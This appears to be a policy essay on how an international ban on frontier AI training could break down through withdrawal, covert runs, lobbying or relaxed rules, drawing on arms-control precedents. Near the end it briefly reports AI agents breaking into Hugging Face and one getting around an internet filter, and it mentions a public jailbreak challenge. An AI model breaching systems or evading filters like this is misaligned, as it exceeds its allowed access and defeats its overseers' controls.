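Progress in algorithms could matter more than any of this. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, matching a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. The cluster of 100,000 chips could do that in about five days. After five years, 1,000 hidden chips could do it in two months. The decade of delay from dismantling is also only an estimate, and it would shrink if researchers learned to train on ordinary computers.

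### Withdrawing from the agreement

A state could return to training openly by withdrawing from the agreement. MIRI's draft would allow this only with 12 months' notice, and only if extraordinary events had jeopardized the state's supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from arms control treaties. During that year, the state would have to place its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes.

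For a small country, those terms would make withdrawal nearly pointless. They are much less credible for the United States and China, which would run the Executive Council. Either government would very likely refuse to give up its data centers at the other's request, and a military strike on a nuclear power's data centers could start a far worse conflict.

Past withdrawals suggest that determined states can leave arms treaties and withstand the consequences. Finke recounts that North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many governments still don't recognize the withdrawal. Sanctions followed North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 but didn't stop its program. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and faced no comparable penalty.

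Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because of a different danger. A country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and begin building a data center. Members need to be able to leave before the data center is finished, and the fastest large one on record took about four months to build. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

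Keeping the clusters intact lets a state withdraw openly and resume training quickly, but it also reduces what the state gains by withdrawing. If the United States gave notice, China could prepare its own clusters and start training on the same day. If there were no AI chips, the first country to rebuild its chip industry might lead for years. Leaving the clusters in place could therefore discourage either power from withdrawing, if both have enough chips and each would notice the other starting early.

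Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or require licenses that several countries must renew to keep chips working. They could also move important clusters to third countries. Any of these would lengthen the breakout time considerably, but would also expose data centers to hackers and political blackmail, which would worry lenders and customers.

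### Breaking the agreement in secret

A secret program needs either hidden chips or a way to deceive inspectors at declared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods, concludes that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the facility needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Controlling known chips stays tractable at much smaller facility sizes, partly because the operator of a central facility can cut power to all its chips from one point.

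Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do another 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or its operators could copy the model and take it off the site.

A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and other evidence could still emerge because the draft protects whistleblowers and lets both countries run their own intelligence operations. But each government would then have to act on incomplete evidence.

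In a post defending the proposal, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says that a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line". If other states have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may stop complying and join the race. The surviving clusters therefore deter states from racing each other only until one believes that a rival has already started.

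### Relaxing the rules

Owners could also resume training without anyone breaking the agreement. Governments might raise the limit on training runs, exempt more kinds of work, stop counting rollouts, or give the inspectorate too little money to check much.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both the United States and China to consent to lasting changes protects the limits from short-term pressure. The requirement does protect them from a campaign in one country, but if companies in both countries wanted the same exemption, each government could agree to it as a concession to the other, and no other member could veto it.

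A return to training could easily start with exemptions. A biology model like Evo 2 needs about twice the computation that the draft permits, and a government could reasonably exempt one for medical research. The next applicant might ask for ten times as much, for a model that also reads scientific papers and plans experiments. Each approval could look reasonable on its own while bringing the permitted models closer to a general one.

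States can also neglect an agreement without formally changing it. Members of the Paris climate agreement were due to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

### What breaking the rules would have to pay

An owner with no other motive than money would keep the rules if

P + c × F > s × V,

where P is the income from permitted work that the owner would give up during the training run, c is the chance of punishment, F is its cost, s is the chance of ending up with a usable stronger model, and V is that model's value.

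Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s can rent them out at $2.17 an hour, the rent estimated earlier for a 38% rise in supply and an elasticity of one. By training on them instead for the 145 days, the owner would give up about $550 million, assuming 80% utilization and subtracting operating costs. Suppose also that a stronger model would be worth $10 billion, that a run has a 50% chance of producing one, and that the penalty is losing the cluster, which cost $4.5 billion.

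If inspectors caught 90% of violations but only after the run had finished, and the owner could still profit from the model, the owner would cheat, because cheating would be worth $5 billion on average and obeying $4.6 billion. If inspectors stopped 90% of runs before completion, the chance of success would fall to 5% and cheating would be worth only $500 million. Permitted income alone would then be slightly more than that, even with no penalty.

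Early detection therefore deters this owner from cheating far more than permitted income does. If rent fell to $1.11 an hour, permitted income over the 145 days would drop to about $260 million, but early detection and the loss of the cluster would still make cheating a very bad bet.

A private owner would also struggle to make money from an illegal model, because its customers and competitors would soon notice that it was selling a better model than anyone could legally train. Secret cheating by a company is therefore most plausible if its government protects it or wants the model for itself.

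For governments, V includes military and intelligence advantages that they could use without selling anything. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a secret 145-day training run could gain either country much of that time. Rental income would hardly matter in their decision. Fear of the model might matter a great deal, because a government that thought superintelligence was likely to kill its citizens would put V below zero.

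Lobbying offers an owner a better balance of risk and reward than cheating, because it is legal and the clusters keep earning in the meantime. If a return to training raised the rent of an H100 from $1.50 an hour to $3, the owner of 100,000 chips would gain about $1.05 billion a year. Counting only one year of that extra rent, the owner could justify spending up to $105 million on a campaign with a 10% chance of success. Several owners could also share the cost.

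### Would steady income make owners defend the rules?

The case for an offramp assumes that people are less likely to oppose an arrangement that pays them. Some companies would do well under a lasting ban. The developer with the best existing model would not face competition from new models. Owners of older chips would benefit from MIRI's limits on new chips, and would lose that benefit if governments abandoned the agreement. These companies might resist a return to training because it would expose them to competition again.

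Membership could also bring income that outsiders lack. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's clusters for approved work, helping poorer countries pay for monitoring, and banning imports of AI services from non-member countries. Outsiders couldn't replace their chips, so their computing power would shrink as the chips wore out. A data center owner in a member country might have more customers because of the agreement.

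The opposing argument is that every surviving cluster has an owner, a workforce and perhaps a local government with an interest in using it fully. If chips sat idle, these groups could tell politicians that the machines exist, the electricity is available, and one more exemption would create jobs. Unpaid debt would make their case more urgent. Dismantled clusters would have no such supporters, but owners would fight much harder to stop an agreement that required dismantling.

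Competition from countries without restrictions could turn even profitable owners against the rules. The MIRI team expects companies there to undercut those that pay for monitoring, and expects the disadvantaged companies to lobby their own governments. It also points out that a developer of superintelligence could make enormous profits but would never have to pay damages if the system killed everyone.

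Income from permitted work probably helps keep the rules in place only while customers use most of the chips. The rules would be most at risk in the first few years, when the freed chips have lowered rents and many loans are still outstanding. If demand kept growing and governments limited new chips, the surplus would shrink and owners would have less reason to want training back. If governments let companies keep adding chips that nobody needed for permitted work, they would strengthen the lobby against their own agreement.

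### Conditions for ending the limits

If the agreement set a date or a test for lifting the restriction, owners would lobby over it. In a study of how an agreement to cap training could end, Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which remove it. None of the past treaties in Finke's survey, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, specifies what the world must achieve before the treaty ends. They mostly regulate how a member may leave.

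A good condition would accurately measure whether AI had become safe to develop. It should also be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom that they are willing to join, and resemble something that has worked before. Finke considers accuracy the most important, and warns that companies would work hard to meet a condition whatever its purpose. Others might try to keep it from being met even after development had become safe.

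One possible condition for raising the cap is that an AI system withstands a determined attack on its safeguards. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. The model would have met the condition if this had been the test, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days.

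A condition based on a low number of AI accidents would be easier to measure but also easier to manipulate. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents, and a company that wanted the limits lifted could report fewer. A low number of accidents with old models would also be weak evidence that newer models are safe.

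Finke recommends setting up an organization to write the conditions during the first five years, when the cap would already apply. MIRI's draft would instead last until its founders agreed that the danger had passed, for instance because researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years |
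| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Clusters of a departing state | Handed over or disabled | No special rule |
| Who can relax the limits | The United States and China together | The members, on a proposal from the new organization |
| If they can't agree | Limits continue | Members extend for two years or the agreement ends |

The last row matters most for owners. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Under MIRI's plan, a government that benefited from the limits could keep them in force indefinitely. Finke's plan is likely to attract more members, but it is also much easier to undo.

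A fixed end date would also affect what owners do with their clusters. Finke expects that developers who don't think the agreement will be renewed will spend its last years preparing for a rapid restart. An H100 might be nearly worn out by then, but the building, power connection and cooling would last longer. An owner might accept several years of poor returns to keep them ready.

### Chemical weapons plants

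The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, let countries convert some of their weapons plants to civilian use instead of demolishing them. A country had to explain why it needed the plant, including its economic reasons, and how it would prevent the plant from remaining on standby for weapons production. All the convention's members then decided on the request.

The OPCW, which enforces the convention, describes the strict physical requirements for converting a plant in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The owner had to destroy all specialized equipment and remove any building features that distinguished it from an ordinary chemical plant. The converted plant couldn't make or use the chemicals on the convention's two most restrictive lists. Inspectors had the right to enter any part of it at any time for ten years and to take samples.

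Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons plants, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed or converted all of them, according to a United Nations conference document. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts 23 conversions, seven of which the OPCW was still monitoring. The best-known violation by a country that had declared its plants was Syria's. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. This case illustrates the risk from what a state fails to declare more than the risk from converted plants.

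The conversion of nerve gas plants to civilian use is the most encouraging precedent for an offramp, but AI clusters would be harder to convert safely. A chemical company can make fertilizer or medicine without the equipment for nerve gas, whereas an inference company needs the same chips that train models. Nerve gas also had almost no commercial market, so the owner of a converted plant had little reason to return to making it.

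The nearest equivalent in a data center is the fast network that training needs. Inspectors could require owners to remove it rather than slow it with software. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a country temporarily used a weapons plant to destroy chemical weapons, restarting production there had to take at least as long as at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. An AI agreement could similarly set a minimum time for returning a cluster to training, and inspectors could test whether the physical changes would make the return take that long.

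### Battleships that became aircraft carriers

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the largest warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. They joined partly for economic reasons. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates accepted limits because an arms race would have strained the economy, and the head of Japan's delegation saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

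The treaty required members to scrap many ships, including some still under construction. But Article IX, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), allowed each country to turn two of them into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". These carriers could displace up to 33,000 tons each, while others were limited to 27,000. A US Navy history concludes that the treaty encouraged countries to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped.

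The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* (Naval Gazing, 2018). The shipyards replaced the planned heavy guns with hangars and flight decks, and the treaty capped the guns that remained. There were no international inspectors. Members had to send each other details of ships they built as replacements, and otherwise relied on what their diplomats and spies could learn. The two American ships weighed about 36,000 tons each, because the US Navy claimed an extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protection against air and submarine attack.

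The hulls converted into aircraft carriers didn't go back to being battleships, but carriers became the more important weapon. In 1930, members of the Washington Naval Treaty tried to close part of the gap in it with a new treaty, which barred them from adding landing decks to existing battleships (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both converted hulls, launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American carrier aircraft sank them at Midway the following year.

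The comparison with data centers is imperfect because a carrier was always a warship, whereas a chatbot is mainly a commercial product. Rebuilding a carrier as a battleship would also have taken years, and other navies would have seen it. But the negotiators in 1922 concentrated on the weapon they knew and left room for one whose importance few of them foresaw. A ban on training could repeat that mistake if longer reasoning and large groups of agents made existing models as dangerous as a new one, since the clusters running them would not have broken any rule.

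### Nuclear facilities with a civilian purpose

India's CIRUS reactor shows what can happen when only a promise restricts how a facility is used. Canada supplied the reactor, near Mumbai, under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Nobody altered the design to prevent it from producing plutonium suitable for weapons, and international inspectors didn't monitor it.

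The reactor started in 1960. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear test in 1974. The government said the test was a peaceful nuclear explosion and therefore did not break its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules. CIRUS kept running until 2010.

An AI agreement with inspectors would be much stronger than the one covering CIRUS. CIRUS was also a state research reactor with no investors to repay, so it offers no evidence about whether income keeps owners in compliance. The dispute over the word "peaceful" is still relevant, because a developer could similarly defend a powerful general model as scientific research.

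The limits on Iran's Fordow plant are closer to what an AI agreement might impose. Iran built the plant inside a mountain to enrich uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher purity, a bomb. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium there for 15 years and to turn the site into a research center. It removed about 1,700 of the site's 2,700 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Of the 1,044 that stayed, it could adapt about a third to make isotopes for medicine and industry with Russian help, and the rest sat idle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit every day.

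The American government said the whole deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was meeting its main commitments. The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow again in November 2019, and Russia suspended the isotope project because the project couldn't share the site with enrichment. By late 2022 Iran was enriching there to 60% purity, not far below weapons grade. In June 2025 the United States bombed the plant, nine days after Israel had begun striking Iran's nuclear sites.

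Inspection worked at Fordow, but the restriction on enrichment still failed when one side stopped delivering the benefits it had promised. The idle centrifuges allowed enrichment to resume quickly. A training ban could fail in the same way if governments promised data center owners a minimum income and a later legislature refused to pay it, or if one country cut another off from new chips.

Fordow belonged to a government that wanted to keep a nuclear option, and isotope production was never going to replace the value of sanctions relief. Most AI data centers, by contrast, belong to companies with many other customers. But their permitted work uses the same machines as training, so these companies could return to training faster than Iran returned to enrichment.

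### Voluntary limits in 2026

Two companies' limits on themselves are more recent evidence, although no treaty bound either company. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Changing its own policy broke no rule, and Anthropic did it for the reason economists would expect: a developer that stops alone may only lose its place.

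On August 18, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 and then restarted it, according to its *Path to Astra*. Three weeks later, an agent got around an internet filter, and OpenAI paused again.

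The August pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt valuable work when it sees a specific danger, but it is weak evidence about a ban lasting years. OpenAI could expect to use the chips again soon, so it had no need to find other customers for them, and its investors had no reason to value it as a company that would never train a better model.

A binding agreement would answer Anthropic's objection as long as each developer believed its rivals were also complying. It would do less to fix the other weakness of these commitments, which is that each company decided for itself when it could continue training. MIRI's draft would give that decision to the United States and China, the two governments with the most to gain from a stronger model and the most owners asking for permission to build one.
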